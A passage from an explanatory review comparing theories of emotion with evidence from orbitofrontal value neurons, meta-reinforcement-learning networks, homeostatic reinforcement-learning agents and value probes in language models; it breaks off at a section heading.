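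Rolls describes LeDoux's approach to consciousness as "quite close to my approach". Both think people become aware of an emotional state when a further system represents it, and both treat people's reports as the best evidence of what they feel. They also reject Jaak Panksepp's approach, which attributed feelings to animals from their behaviour and the circuits beneath their cortex. Rolls objects that scientists do not know how to test for such feelings in many animals.

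In brain scans, OFC activity rises with how pleasant people say a stimulus is, but Rolls concedes that this does not show that the awareness is in the OFC. He makes the same point about electrical stimulation by comparing it to a pinprick, which makes a person aware of pain although the awareness is not in the finger. He and LeDoux still disagree about whether the lateral prefrontal cortex or some other system produces the awareness, how much the OFC contributes to it, and whether the state that comes before it should be called "emotion".

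### Emotions as motives, functions or constructions

The philosopher Andrea Scarantino would call these circuits emotion circuits. In *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?*, Scarantino (2018) defines a *basic emotion* as an evolved program that prioritises a type of action, such as getting away from a danger, while learning and circumstances determine the details. The program can run with or without a feeling. He points out that ordinary speech also uses emotion words for causes of behaviour, as when someone says that Tom shot the bear because he was afraid.

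Scarantino and LeDoux describe threat circuits in much the same way. Scarantino argues that their important disagreement is about what a theory of emotion should explain. LeDoux wants to explain feelings, while Scarantino wants to explain how emotions motivate behaviour. By Scarantino's standard, a value neuron would contribute to an emotion if its signal helped one action take priority over others. A monkey calmly choosing between two juices could therefore have strong value signals and no emotion.

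Ralph Adolphs distinguishes fear from the feeling of being afraid, and he extends this distinction to emotions in general. According to *Disgust as a primary emotional system and its clinical relevance*, he also separates the emotion, a functional biological state, from concepts of emotion and from the ability to attribute emotions to others. Adolphs and David Anderson define emotions as internal brain states that cause changes in behaviour, the body, other mental states and sometimes awareness. *Are emotional states based in the brain?* quotes this definition and objects to the assumption that the brain alone is enough for an emotion.

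Under this definition, value neurons must do more than track a monkey's choices to count as part of an emotion. The state they help to produce should also affect things such as heart rate, attention and memory. The definition also makes the case of S.M., the patient without an amygdala, clearer. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* treats her as lacking many functions of a fear state, which is a separate question from whether she can experience fear.

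Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory differs most from Rolls's. According to *Using the theory of constructed emotion*, she distinguishes specific emotions from *core affect*, a blend of how pleasant or unpleasant a person feels and how aroused. In her theory, the brain constructs an emotion such as anger by interpreting sensations from the body and the world. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* adds that people learn the concepts they use for this interpretation from their own past and their culture. Kristen Lindquist, who takes a similar view, suggests in *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain* (2026) that prediction in the brain might itself give rise to feelings of pleasantness and arousal.

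If Barrett is right, value neurons may help to make an experience pleasant or unpleasant, but no group of them should be dedicated to anger or fear. The same value signal could be part of different emotions, depending on which concept the brain applied. Rolls objects that this does not systematically explain why different rewards and punishers produce different emotions. He also thinks Barrett relies too heavily on signals from the body. He cites patients whose autonomic nerves, which control responses such as heart rate, had degenerated. They performed normally on a gambling task and on several tests of emotion and social understanding. This is strong evidence that a person can perform such tasks without current feedback from those nerves, but weaker evidence against Barrett, because a brain that predicts the body's state might keep using its predictions when the feedback is poor.

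### What is evidence and what is definition

Suppose activity in a woman's OFC still varies with the value of food and she chooses her meals sensibly, but she reports that nothing she eats gives her any pleasure. The theorists could agree on every fact about her and still disagree about whether food produces an emotion in her.

| Theorist | Does food produce an emotion in her? |
|---|---|
| Rolls | yes, but she does not feel it |
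| LeDoux | no, because an emotion is a conscious experience |
| Scarantino | yes, if the food gives some action priority |
| Adolphs | yes, if the food produces a state with the usual effects on her body, mind and behaviour |
| Barrett | only if her brain interprets her state as an emotion |

Experiments can show whether her value signals are normal, whether they affect her heart rate and whether she can feel other pleasures. More recordings from her OFC would not settle whether the unfelt state is an emotion, because that depends on how we choose to use the word.

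Scarantino gives two tests for a scientific definition of emotion. It should pick out things similar enough to what people already call emotions, and scientists should be able to make interesting generalisations about everything it covers. Rolls's definition does reasonably well on the first test. It includes fear of an approaching bus and happiness at being praised, but it also seems to include a monkey's response to its two-hundredth drop of juice, which few people would call an emotion.

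On the second test, the definition has helped researchers find neurons whose responses track value and change when rewards change. Rolls defends it on these grounds, as an operational definition that scientists could adopt "pro tem" (for the time being). But he acknowledges that one of his most important generalisations, that a reward loses value with repetition, does not hold for punishers. The definition's usefulness for studying value also does not show that value and emotion are the same subject.

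LeDoux's definition is closer to what most people mean when they say they are afraid, but it makes emotion hard to study in monkeys, which provide the most precise evidence. His advice still seems sound for describing that evidence. It is safer to say that a neuron fires when an expected reward does not arrive than to say that the monkey is frustrated.

The findings favour Rolls on some factual points. OFC neurons can stop responding to one food while still responding to another, as he would expect if each reward has its own value signal. LeDoux's circuits alone do not predict this, because banana and blackcurrant juice both supply energy, but he expects that researchers will need to divide the circuits more finely, so the result does not contradict him. Core affect does not predict separate signals either, since it needs only a general sense of good and bad, but Barrett's theory allows the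 brain to represent foods in more detail.

The cheese and body-odour experiment gives no reason to prefer either theory. Rolls takes it to show that words can change the reward value of a smell, and Barrett could take it as an example of how a concept shapes an experience. Both would expect the label to alter the men's ratings and the activity of their medial OFC.

### Experiments that could separate the theories

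An older experiment shows why the theories are hard to separate. Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected people with adrenaline and left them with an actor who was either provoking or playful. People's emotions depended on how the actor behaved. Rolls concludes that the rewards and punishers in the situation determine which emotion a person feels, while adrenaline changes only its strength. LeDoux builds on Schachter and Singer's own theory, in which people interpret their arousal. The experiment fits both theories because the actor's behavior was a reinforcer and also gave people a reason to interpret their arousal as they did.

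A better experiment would change the interpretation and keep the reinforcer the same. All participants would lose the same amount of money and have the same chance of winning it back. Beforehand, half would read a neutral text about anger and half a similar text about sadness. Rolls's theory predicts the same emotion in both groups, because the loss and the possible actions are the same. If the first group became angry and the second sad, with equal value signals in the OFC, Barrett's theory would explain the difference more naturally. Rolls does allow thoughts to affect emotion, so he could suggest that the text changed how people valued the loss, but equal OFC signals would make that less likely.

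Another experiment could look for value coding without feeling. Rolls's group found that neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys respond for about 30 milliseconds to pictures shown so briefly that people cannot report seeing them. Under conditions in which people can see the pictures, the neurons respond for 50 milliseconds or more. Researchers could show pictures of food equally briefly to people with electrodes in the OFC. If the OFC signalled the value of an unseen food and people felt no different, that value signal would not be enough for a feeling. Rolls could accept this result, since he allows for unfelt emotions, but it would count against the view that OFC activity is itself the feeling of pleasure.

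Researchers could test LeDoux's candidate, the lateral prefrontal cortex, against the OFC by disrupting it with magnetic stimulation while people ate. LeDoux's theory predicts that strong enough disruption would reduce people's pleasure even if their OFC activity still tracked the food's value. The researchers would have to check that people could still use the rating scale and remember what they had tasted. Even then, the result might not distinguish LeDoux's theory from Rolls's, because Rolls thinks that feelings depend on reasoning and language systems, some of which are in the neighbouring inferior frontal cortex. If people felt as much pleasure as before despite strong disruption on both sides of the brain, that would count against LeDoux's theory.

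Habits could provide a test of Rolls's theory, because he holds that emotion weakens as an action becomes habitual. Experimenters could train monkeys until they kept responding for a food they no longer wanted, and record their heart rates and OFC neurons throughout. If the neurons still tracked the food's value accurately after the bodily signs of emotion disappeared, value coding would have continued without what Rolls calls emotion, and he would have to say what else an emotional state requires. If the neurons' responses faded along with the bodily signs, his case for linking value coding to emotion would be stronger.

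## Can a trained network reverse as quickly as the prefrontal cortex?

Artificial networks trained on enough reversals can switch their choice after a single missed reward, with no further change to their connections. Researchers at DeepMind have proposed that the prefrontal cortex learns to reverse quickly in the same way, and an experiment on the mouse OFC supports part of the proposal. The networks have no hunger or thirst, and some learn to reverse without any reward in their training, so fast reversal alone is poor evidence of emotion.

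### Learning to learn

In 1949 Harry Harlow gave monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food. After six trials he replaced both objects with new ones, and he repeated this with hundreds of pairs. At first the monkeys were slow to learn which object in each pair covered the food. With enough practice they chose correctly from the second trial onwards, because they could work out the right object from the result of the first.

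*Meta-reinforcement learning* gives an artificial network this kind of skill through two learning processes. The slow one adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, its *weights*, over thousands of related tasks. The fast one happens within a single task and changes only the network's activity, while the weights stay fixed. The network must be *recurrent*, meaning that its units feed back to one another, so that activity from one trial can affect the next. Its inputs are what is currently in view, its last action, and the reward that followed. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an early account of the method, stresses that the fast process can work very differently from the algorithm that trained the weights.

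Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, train their networks with a standard method called actor-critic learning. The network has two kinds of output. The "actor" gives each action a its probability π(a | s) in the current situation s. The "critic" gives V(s), an estimate of the *value function*, which is the total future reward expected from that situation. After each action, the training program compares this estimate with what followed:

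Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

δₜ = Rₜ − V(sₜ)

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The prediction error δ is positive when the outcome is better than the critic estimated. The program then changes the weights slightly to reduce

L = −δₜ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + ½b δₜ² − c H(π)

The first term makes an action more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one. The second makes the critic more accurate. The third keeps the network trying alternatives, and H measures how random its choices are. The constants b and c weight the last two terms. No term refers to reversal, so the network can learn to reverse only from the tasks it practises.

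### A reversal, trial by trial

Suppose that on every trial one of two pictures, A or B, brings a reward of 1 and the other brings 0, and that the experimenter occasionally switches which picture is rewarded. A trained network with fixed weights would behave as follows.

| Trial | Last action and reward | What the activity represents | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 1 | A is good | A | 1 |
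| 2 (just after the swap) | A, 1 | A is good | A | 0 |
| 3 | A, 0 | B is good | B | 1 |
| 4 | B, 1 | B is good | B | 1 |

The error on trial 2 is unavoidable. On trial 3, the input "A, 0" pushes the activity into a different pattern, which the output weights turn into a choice of B.

Early in training, the same input would not have had this effect. Suppose the critic still estimates 0.5 in every situation, and γ is 0, so later rewards are ignored. If the network repeats A after "A, 0", δ is −0.5, and if it tries B, δ is +0.5. Both errors make the network slightly more likely to switch after "A, 0" next time. Over thousands of swaps, these small changes add up to a reliable habit of switching.

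When rewards are uncertain, switching after one missed reward would be a mistake. Suppose the better picture is rewarded 70% of the time and the worse one 30%. An ideal observer who starts out 95% sure that A is better would still be 89% sure after one unrewarded choice of A, 78% after two and 60% after three. Only a fourth in a row would make B the better choice. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) explains that this kind of training approximates the best possible policy if the network is flexible enough and training finds the best weights.

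### A model of prefrontal cortex and dopamine

Wang and Kurth-Nelson suggest that the brain uses both slow and fast learning. In their model, the recurrent network represents the prefrontal cortex and the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus connected to it. Dopamine, which midbrain neurons release in proportion to prediction errors, slowly trains the network's connections. The trained network then learns quickly through changes in its activity. They simulated six groups of experiments, always with the connection weights fixed during testing.

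| Original experiment | How the network compared |
|---|---|
| Monkeys chose between two targets whose payoffs kept changing | similar choices; units encoded the last action, last reward and current value, as prefrontal neurons do |
| People chose during stable and volatile periods | also learned faster in volatile periods; 37% of units tracked volatility |
| Monkeys saw targets on two sides, and the rewarded side sometimes swapped | prediction errors reflected the new value of the untried side, more strongly than in the monkeys |
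| People and rats made choices that led to a reward in two steps | used the structure of the task, more consistently than the people did |
| Harlow's monkeys learned new pairs of objects | learned in one trial, but only in 14 of 50 networks |
| Rats chose while experimenters boosted or blocked dopamine | choices shifted in the same directions, in a modified network |

The third experiment, by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, is the most relevant to reversal. After a monkey found that the reward for one side had changed, its dopamine neurons responded differently the next time a target appeared on the other side. The monkey had not yet experienced the new outcome on that side, so their responses must have reflected an inference. The 1983 OFC recordings did not provide this kind of evidence that single neurons follow a rule.

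The simulated network reproduced the effect after 100,000 short training episodes. At the start of each trial, its activity fell into one of two clusters, depending on which side was currently good, and it jumped to the other cluster after a reversal. These clusters resemble the two rule states in Deco and Rolls's attractor model, but here they emerged from training.

Rolls and colleagues argue that *model-free* reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards without a model of the task, cannot explain one-trial reversal. This is true of a learner that stores one value per stimulus. But Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained their networks with a model-free method, and the trained networks switched as if they followed a rule. Rolls and colleagues also say that people and monkeys acquire fast reversal through repeated reversals, which fits the networks well.

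The match with the brain is only qualitative, since Wang and Kurth-Nelson did not fit the networks to the data. They also treat the prefrontal cortex as a single network and leave the particular role of the OFC for later work. Training was demanding in the Harlow simulation, where the 14 successful networks took a median of 4,875 episodes to go from first beating chance to their best performance. Harlow's monkeys needed about 300 pairs of objects, but they already had years of experience with objects and food.

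### Synapses and activity in the mouse OFC

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested whether the mouse OFC supports both the slow and the fast process. Thirsty mice licked a spout on the left or right for water. On each trial, one spout had a 60% chance of holding a drop and the other had a 10% chance (or 52.5% and 17.5%), and the odds changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of training, the mice learned to favour the side that had recently paid off.

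To interfere with the slow process, the researchers gave OFC neurons a protein that, under blue light, blocks an enzyme that synapses need in order to strengthen. They switched on the light for three seconds after every choice throughout 30 sessions. The five mice with this protein were slower to learn to use recent rewards than five mice without it. But the same treatment had no detectable effect on the choices of another five mice that were already experts.

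The researchers then silenced the OFC in six expert mice on about 13% of trials. On those trials, the mice largely ignored recent rewards and relied on a side preference that drifted over days. Their use of past rewards mostly recovered on the next trials. Together, the experiments are good evidence that mice need synaptic change in the OFC to learn the skill efficiently and ongoing OFC activity to use it. Other kinds of synaptic change could still play a role within a session, because the protein blocks only one kind.

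Hattori and colleagues also trained five networks of 100 recurrent units on the task. Silencing 30% of the units just before a choice reduced the networks' reliance on past rewards, as silencing the OFC had in mice. Value signals grew stronger and more stable with training in both the mice and the networks. However, the researchers updated the networks' weights only between sessions to make them rely on activity within a session, so they built in the separation between slow and fast learning that they had discovered in the mice. Unlike the mice, the networks also learned to alternate sides to collect drops that had been waiting.

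This experiment provides less evidence about one-trial reversal in primates, because the rewards were so uncertain that the mice had to weigh several past trials. Rolls also doubts that the rodent OFC corresponds to most of the primate OFC.

### Other routes to fast reversal

A network can learn to reverse quickly even if training never changes its recurrent connections. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *A neural network model for the orbitofrontal cortex and task space acquisition*, used a *reservoir*, a pool of units with random, fixed connections. Its inputs were the choice, A or B, and whether a reward followed. Training changed only the connections from the pool to the output. Some units happened to respond most to a combination, such as "A with reward" or "A without reward". Training could link the first combination to choosing A and the second to choosing B, and a reversal did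 not erase either link. When all training stopped after 50 reversals, the network continued to reverse within a few trials.

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, found that rewards strongly influenced mice's next choices, but that activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons at the time of the outcome did not. In their alternative model, the cortex learns hidden task states by predicting what it will observe, and only the basal ganglia learn from reward prediction errors. Their result counts against the modified network in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's rat simulation, in which dopamine itself signals the reward. It does not rule out Wang and Kurth-Nelson's main model, in which the taste of the reward could provide that signal while dopamine shapes connections over a longer period.

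*Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* (Kim, Chow and Averbeck, 2025) compared 40 recurrent networks with hundreds of neurons recorded at once in the upper side of the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The better of two options gave a reward 70% of the time and the worse one 30%. In both the monkeys and the networks, a pattern of activity that tracked the probability of a reversal rose after a missed reward and fell after a reward, until the choice switched abruptly. Lowering this activity in the networks delayed the switch, and raising it made the switch happen sooner. But the researchers had trained the networks to copy a statistical model of the monkeys' behaviour, so their abrupt switching is not independent evidence that learning from reward produces abrupt switches.

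Language models can also reverse. They are *transformers*, which can use all the text so far but do not carry activity from trial to trial as a recurrent network does. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave people and models four made-up words, each with a correct response of "left" or "right" that earned $5 or $25. The correct response to every word reversed at unannounced points. Someone who infers the change from one error can respond correctly to the other words straight away.

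In sessions that the researchers classed as showing inference, accuracy on the trial after the error was above 90% in people and about 80% in models. Both figures are inflated because the researchers selected the sessions by accuracy on that same trial. Only 16.2% of the untuned models' sessions qualified. Further training on text records of other reversal tasks raised this to 76.1%, and average accuracy on the trial after the error rose from 45% to 77%. The models came from 2024 and 2025, and larger ones did better, so the 16.2% rate may not apply to current models.

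### How close is the match?

Trained networks can switch after one error, as the students in Rolls's task nearly always did. Macaques are less consistent. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) compared people and macaques with the ideal strategy when rewards are certain, which is to repeat a choice that wins and switch after one that loses. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the average deviation from this strategy was 0.007 in people and 0.134 in macaques. A network that always switches after one error may therefore be a better model of a practised student than of a macaque.

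The systems differ more in how they detect errors. In Deco and Rolls's model, dedicated non-reward neurons reset the rule. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's main model has no such units built in, and after training it can switch without the prediction error that trained it. In Zhang's reservoir, random connections gave some units a preference for "A without reward", which suggests that some non-reward neurons could arise by chance. Finding a few such neurons in the OFC is therefore weak evidence for a system specialised for frustration, although random mixing would not obviously explain a burst that lasts ten seconds.

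Practice matters for both brains and networks. Wang and Kurth-Nelson found that a network identified the better of two options faster if it had trained on pairs in which a higher reward for one option meant a lower reward for the other. Zeng and Wang also increased inference without training on reversal sequences, by pushing the models' internal activity to separate the two sets of rules more consistently. This raised the share of inference sessions to 43.2%, well below the share reached with practice.

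The networks and the OFC differ most in how damage affects reversal. When Zhang and colleagues removed 50 units that preferred "A with reward", the network failed to reach the required accuracy in more than half of the blocks in which A was the rewarded choice. Removing 50 random units did much less harm. Macaques can lose most of areas 11, 13 and 14 and still reverse normally between two objects, so other regions must be able to support reversal. *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit* (2026) reports that briefly disrupting the dorsomedial frontal cortex, the thalamus or the hippocampus with ultrasound impaired reversal in macaques, and that the impairment differed by region. The artificial networks are therefore better models of a circuit spread across the brain than of the OFC alone.

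Zhang and colleagues also removed the reward input while leaving every unit in place. The network then no longer became faster with repeated reversals, which they compare to the effect of OFC lesions. In macaques, suction lesions may be the closer comparison because they also cut fibres.

### Reversal without needs

None of these networks has anything like Rolls's primary reinforcers. Their reward is a number chosen by a programmer, and it satisfies no bodily need. The number could count as a reinforcer in the broad sense, because getting a 1 after choosing A makes the network more likely to choose A again. But if that were enough for emotion, a network of 48 simulated units would be frustrated whenever it got a 0, which is hard to believe.

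Wang and Kurth-Nelson point out that, after training, the input can be any signal closely correlated with reward, so a light that meant "correct" could trigger the same switch. Zeng and Wang's further training involved no reward, since the models learned only to predict text, including the dollar amounts.

This result weakens the case for treating fast reversal as a sign of emotion. Switching after one error shows that an animal can use an outcome to work out which situation it is in, and a system to which outcomes don't matter can do that too. The result does not refute Rolls, whose definition of emotion never treated fast reversal as sufficient. He and his colleagues may also be right that people need fast reversal in social life, for example to change the subject when a listener frowns. But to connect reversal with emotion, researchers would need evidence that the missing reward matters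 to the animal. They could test whether a monkey's non-reward neurons fire less when juice fails to arrive after the monkey has drunk its fill.

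## Can an artificial agent's rewards depend on its internal needs?

A programmer can make food less rewarding as an agent fills up by defining reward as the reduction of a simulated need. Agents trained this way learn to keep their internal levels near a target. Monkeys tire of one flavour while still wanting another that is equally nourishing, but these agents would need a further variable to behave this way.

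In most reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the reward for each event. An agent that gets one point for food the first time still gets one point the hundredth time, whereas a monkey that has drunk its fill of juice pushes the syringe away. According to *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, the vast majority of reinforcement learning theories do not address the bodily origins of reward.

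### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, fill this gap with an old idea from the psychologist Clark Hull, that animals act to reduce drives such as hunger. They describe the agent's *internal state* Hₜ as a list of levels h₁, h₂ and so on, which might stand for glucose or body temperature. Each level has a *set point* h*, its ideal value. The *drive* D is the distance of the internal state from the set points:

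D(Hₜ) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ,ₜ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

If an outcome changes the levels by Kₜ, its reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ + Kₜ)

Suppose an agent has one need, with a set point of 10, and a meal adds 3 units. The table gives the meal's reward when drive is the distance from the set point (n = m = 1) and when it is the square of that distance (n = 4, m = 2).

| Level before the meal | Level after | Reward, simple distance | Reward, squared distance |
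|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 27 |
| 7 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| 8 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 12 | −1 | −3 |

With simple distance, the meal rewards a very hungry agent at level 4 no more than a slightly hungry one at level 7. Keramati and Gutkin therefore choose n > m > 1, which makes food more rewarding the hungrier the agent is. This choice also makes one need reduce the reward for meeting another. If the agent at level 4 is also 6 units short of water, the meal's reward in the squared version falls from 27 to about 14. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to the way hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. The monkey satiety recordings cannot show whether OFC neurons follow the same rule, because the animals went without food and water together.

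### Maximising reward and staying stable

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent which maximises this kind of reward also keeps its internal state as close as possible to the set point. Let γ be the discount factor for later rewards, and let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be the drive at each step. The total reward along a path is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

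The starting drive D₀ is the same for every path, so the path with the most reward is the one with the least total drive, discounted in the same way. The proof requires γ to be below 1 and every path to end at the set point.

Without discounting, the route to a given internal state doesn't affect the total reward. Suppose drive is simply the distance from the setpoint. An agent at level 4 could eat two meals and reach 10, or starve to level 1 and then eat three. Both paths earn 6. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the direct path earns 5.7 and the detour about 4.3. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards. However, the argument depends on how they define reward. An agent penalized at every step by the size of its current drive would avoid the detour even without discounting.

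The proof also concerns the best possible behaviour, which a learning agent may never find. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents "needs" to explore, pick things up and open doors while they learned a game that required them to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Some agents also had an action that reset all their needs to zero. These agents solved the game in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without the action.

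The agents could have earned more reward by solving the task. By the same algebra, relieving needs could earn an agent at most its starting drive of 0.75 in one game, and Metoyer found a solution worth more than that in each of 200 layouts. The agents failed to learn these solutions, and their choices stayed close to random. In one version of the experiment, subtracting 0.1 points for each use of the reset action restored success in every run.

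### Simulated bodies

Food changes the body slowly, but animals find it rewarding as soon as they taste it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore let the agent use taste to estimate what a food will do to its internal state. They simulated a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that put the same amount straight into their stomachs. The simulated agents did the same, because they estimated that water they could not taste would have no effect.

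To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for very tasty food, which makes the agent's internal level settle above the set point. The bonus stays the same however much the agent eats, which does not fit the OFC neurons that stop responding even to sweet juice once the animal is full.

In this first model, an agent that reached its set point could stay there by doing nothing. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, made the levels drift all the time and defined reward as the rate at which drive falls:

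r(t) = −dD/dt

One study showed that maximising reward still minimises discounted drive. Its agent also got tired, and had to learn from experience how its body worked and where to find four resources. After training, the agent expected its internal state to deviate less from its set point in future when it was near the resource it lacked.

A later version, described in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024), used two resources with set points of 1 and 2. Early in training, the agent's levels of both resources fell below zero. It began to reach the first set point by 6,000 steps and to approach the second by 8,000. Both experiments are demonstrations in a single simple world with no random events.

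In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) gave their agent a simulated four-legged body with eight joints. It learned to walk to red and blue food and to balance its intake of two nutrients. They then offered it only food with a fixed, unbalanced mix, so it had to eat too much of one nutrient, too little of the other, or both. The agent compromised in one of three ways seen in real animals, depending on its simulated metabolism. But the researchers designed the three metabolisms with these patterns in mind, so the match does not show that real animals work this way.

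Two other studies linked one agent's drive to another's. In Yoshida and Man (2024), *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, one agent could eat food or pass it to a partner that could not reach any. Agents that could see the partner's energy level but gained nothing from raising it rarely shared. They shared when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to their own:

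D = D(own) + 0.5 D(partner)

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, then hid the partner's energy level and showed the agent only an "expression" of it. The agent learned how its own expressions related to its own energy, and used this to infer the partner's energy. In a task where the agent could infer the partner's state but had to carry the food along a corridor, pairs survived for about 2,600 to 2,800 steps when the agent also shared the partner's drive, and only about 350 when it did not.

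In these simulations, recognising a partner's need was not enough to make an agent help. This is expected when the partner's welfare adds nothing to the agent's reward, but it is relevant to the patients with ventromedial damage who gave no extra money to a suffering stranger.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, describes proposals to extend the approach to money and social contact by giving them set points. Keramati and Gutkin call rewards without a bodily regulatory system a key challenge for their theory. Rolls lists many such rewards as primary reinforcers, including solving intellectual problems and flowers, for which a set point is hard to define.

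### Two flavours with the same nutrients

In the homeostatic model, a food's reward value depends only on its expected effect on the body. Glucose solution and blackcurrant juice both supply sugar and water, so a monkey full of one should largely lose interest in the other. But feeding a monkey one of them to satiety left OFC responses to the other almost unchanged. Adding more nutrients to the model would not fix this, because a food's shape, colour and smell also affect satiety.

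The model therefore needs a separate variable for each flavour, which rises when the agent tastes it and fades afterwards. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, developed a variable of this kind for systems that recommend things such as music. Leaving out random noise, the satiation s of item k and the reward for choosing it are

sₖ,ₜ = gₖ(sₖ,ₜ₋₁ + uₖ,ₜ₋₁)

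rewardₖ,ₜ = bₖ − λₖsₖ,ₜ

Here u is 1 if the item was chosen on the previous step and 0 otherwise, g is the share of satiation that remains from one step to the next, b is the item's initial reward, and λ sets how strongly satiation reduces it. If b is 3, g is 0.8 and λ is 1.5, playing the same song four times in a row gives rewards of 3, 1.8, 0.84 and 0.07, while an unplayed song is still worth 3. When all items have the same properties, the best strategy is to rotate through them.

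A programmer could subtract λₖsₖ from the drive-reduction reward to get both kinds of satiety. Similar flavours would have to share some of their satiation, as they do in people. In Rolls and colleagues' model of depleted synapses, eating a food reduces its signal proportionally instead of by subtraction, so its value can approach zero but not become negative. This fits the neuronal recordings better, because the responses fell to the spontaneous rate even as the monkey came to reject the food actively.

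Liu and colleagues' model has no body or needs, yet it reproduces sensory-specific satiety, the kind of satiety that the OFC recordings show most clearly. When a neuron stops responding to one food but not another, this is therefore weak evidence that its signal depends on hunger. A reduced response to foods the monkey had not eaten would be better evidence.

An agent that stores only the rewards it has received in each internal state could not pass the devaluation test the first time, because it would have no value for a peanut object it had never chosen while full of peanuts. Keramati and Gutkin also describe an agent that predicts which food an action will bring and then works out the food's reward from its current internal state. That agent could pass the first time. Monkeys without areas 11 and 13 behave more like the agent that only stores values.

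### Is "energy" a need?

One answer is that a variable labelled "energy" is just part of the environment's state. The designer still fixes the reward, but as a function of both the agent's position and its energy. If the programmer renamed the variable "water in the bucket" and the same actions changed it in the same way, the agent would learn the same behaviour. Even according to the 2025 review, the boundary between an agent and its environment is often hard to define. Metoyer's agents had a "need" to open doors, and the agent in the 2024 simulation kept acting even when its level of either resource fell below zero.

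Another answer is that energy is a need if the agent's ability to keep going depends on it. Yoshida and Man require a "vulnerable" body, in which low energy makes it harder for the agent to get more. In one of their simulations, an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move until its partner feeds it. This criterion excludes the need to open doors, but it also counts too many things as needs. A chess program that loses its queen is less able to protect its other pieces, but few people would say that it needs a queen as an animal needs food. A robot whose battery powers its own controller is a stronger case, because a flat battery stops the controller, whereas when a simulated agent "dies", the program starts another episode with the same network.

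Rolls's theory is compatible with either answer because he counts anything an animal will work for as a reward, whether or not the animal needs it. The question matters more to Damasio, who has proposed, with Kingson Man, robots whose feelings would come from regulating their own internal states. The simulations measured only levels and choices, so they provide no evidence of feelings.

One test for frustration is to check whether a monkey's non-reward neurons respond less to missing juice when the monkey is full. This test is limited because the agent in the worked example would show the same pattern. With simple distance, missing an expected meal produces a prediction error of −3 at level 4 but only −1 at level 8. A weaker response in the full monkey would show that the neurons' signal depends on the juice's current value, but not that the monkey was frustrated.

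## Do language models hold value representations like those in the brain?

Language models contain internal signals that predict whether an answer will be right, and others that change what the models choose. Some of these signals represent how good an option is separately from what it is, as orbitofrontal neurons do. But the 2026 experiments that found these signals did not test whether they fall when a reward loses its value or switch when rewards are swapped, and much of the evidence for value coding in the OFC comes from those two tests.

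### A probe for expected success

A language model represents each *token* (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, which each layer of the network reads and adds to. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) searched hidden states for a value function, which they define as the chance that the model will go on to answer correctly. They call each position in the list a neuron, but "unit" is less misleading because each position holds one number in a list that the whole network shares.

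Their tool was a *probe*, a small separate network that reads the hidden state s and gives an estimate V(s). The language model wrote answers to problems and earned a reward r of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training compared each estimate with the one before it, and the last estimate with the reward:

δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) during the answer

δ = r − V(s) at the end

Here γ is so close to 1 that it makes almost no difference. If the estimates are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 and the answer is right, the errors are 0, 0.5 and 0.1. Training adjusts only the probe, not the language model, to reduce the squared errors, so the probe's estimates become more consistent with one another and with the outcome.

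Xu and colleagues then removed inputs from the probe, starting with those it weighted least. Its predictions hardly got worse, even when it used fewer than 1% of the model's units, and even though they tested it before the model had written any of its answer.

At the start, the probe ranked a problem the model would solve above one it would fail about 67% of the time across four models and two sets of problems, compared with 50% for guessing. Question length alone gave 62%, and in the smallest model it beat the probe on both sets, so some of the early signal may reflect how hard a question looks. Once the model had finished its answer, the probe's accuracy was mostly above 80%.

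### Units that track surprise

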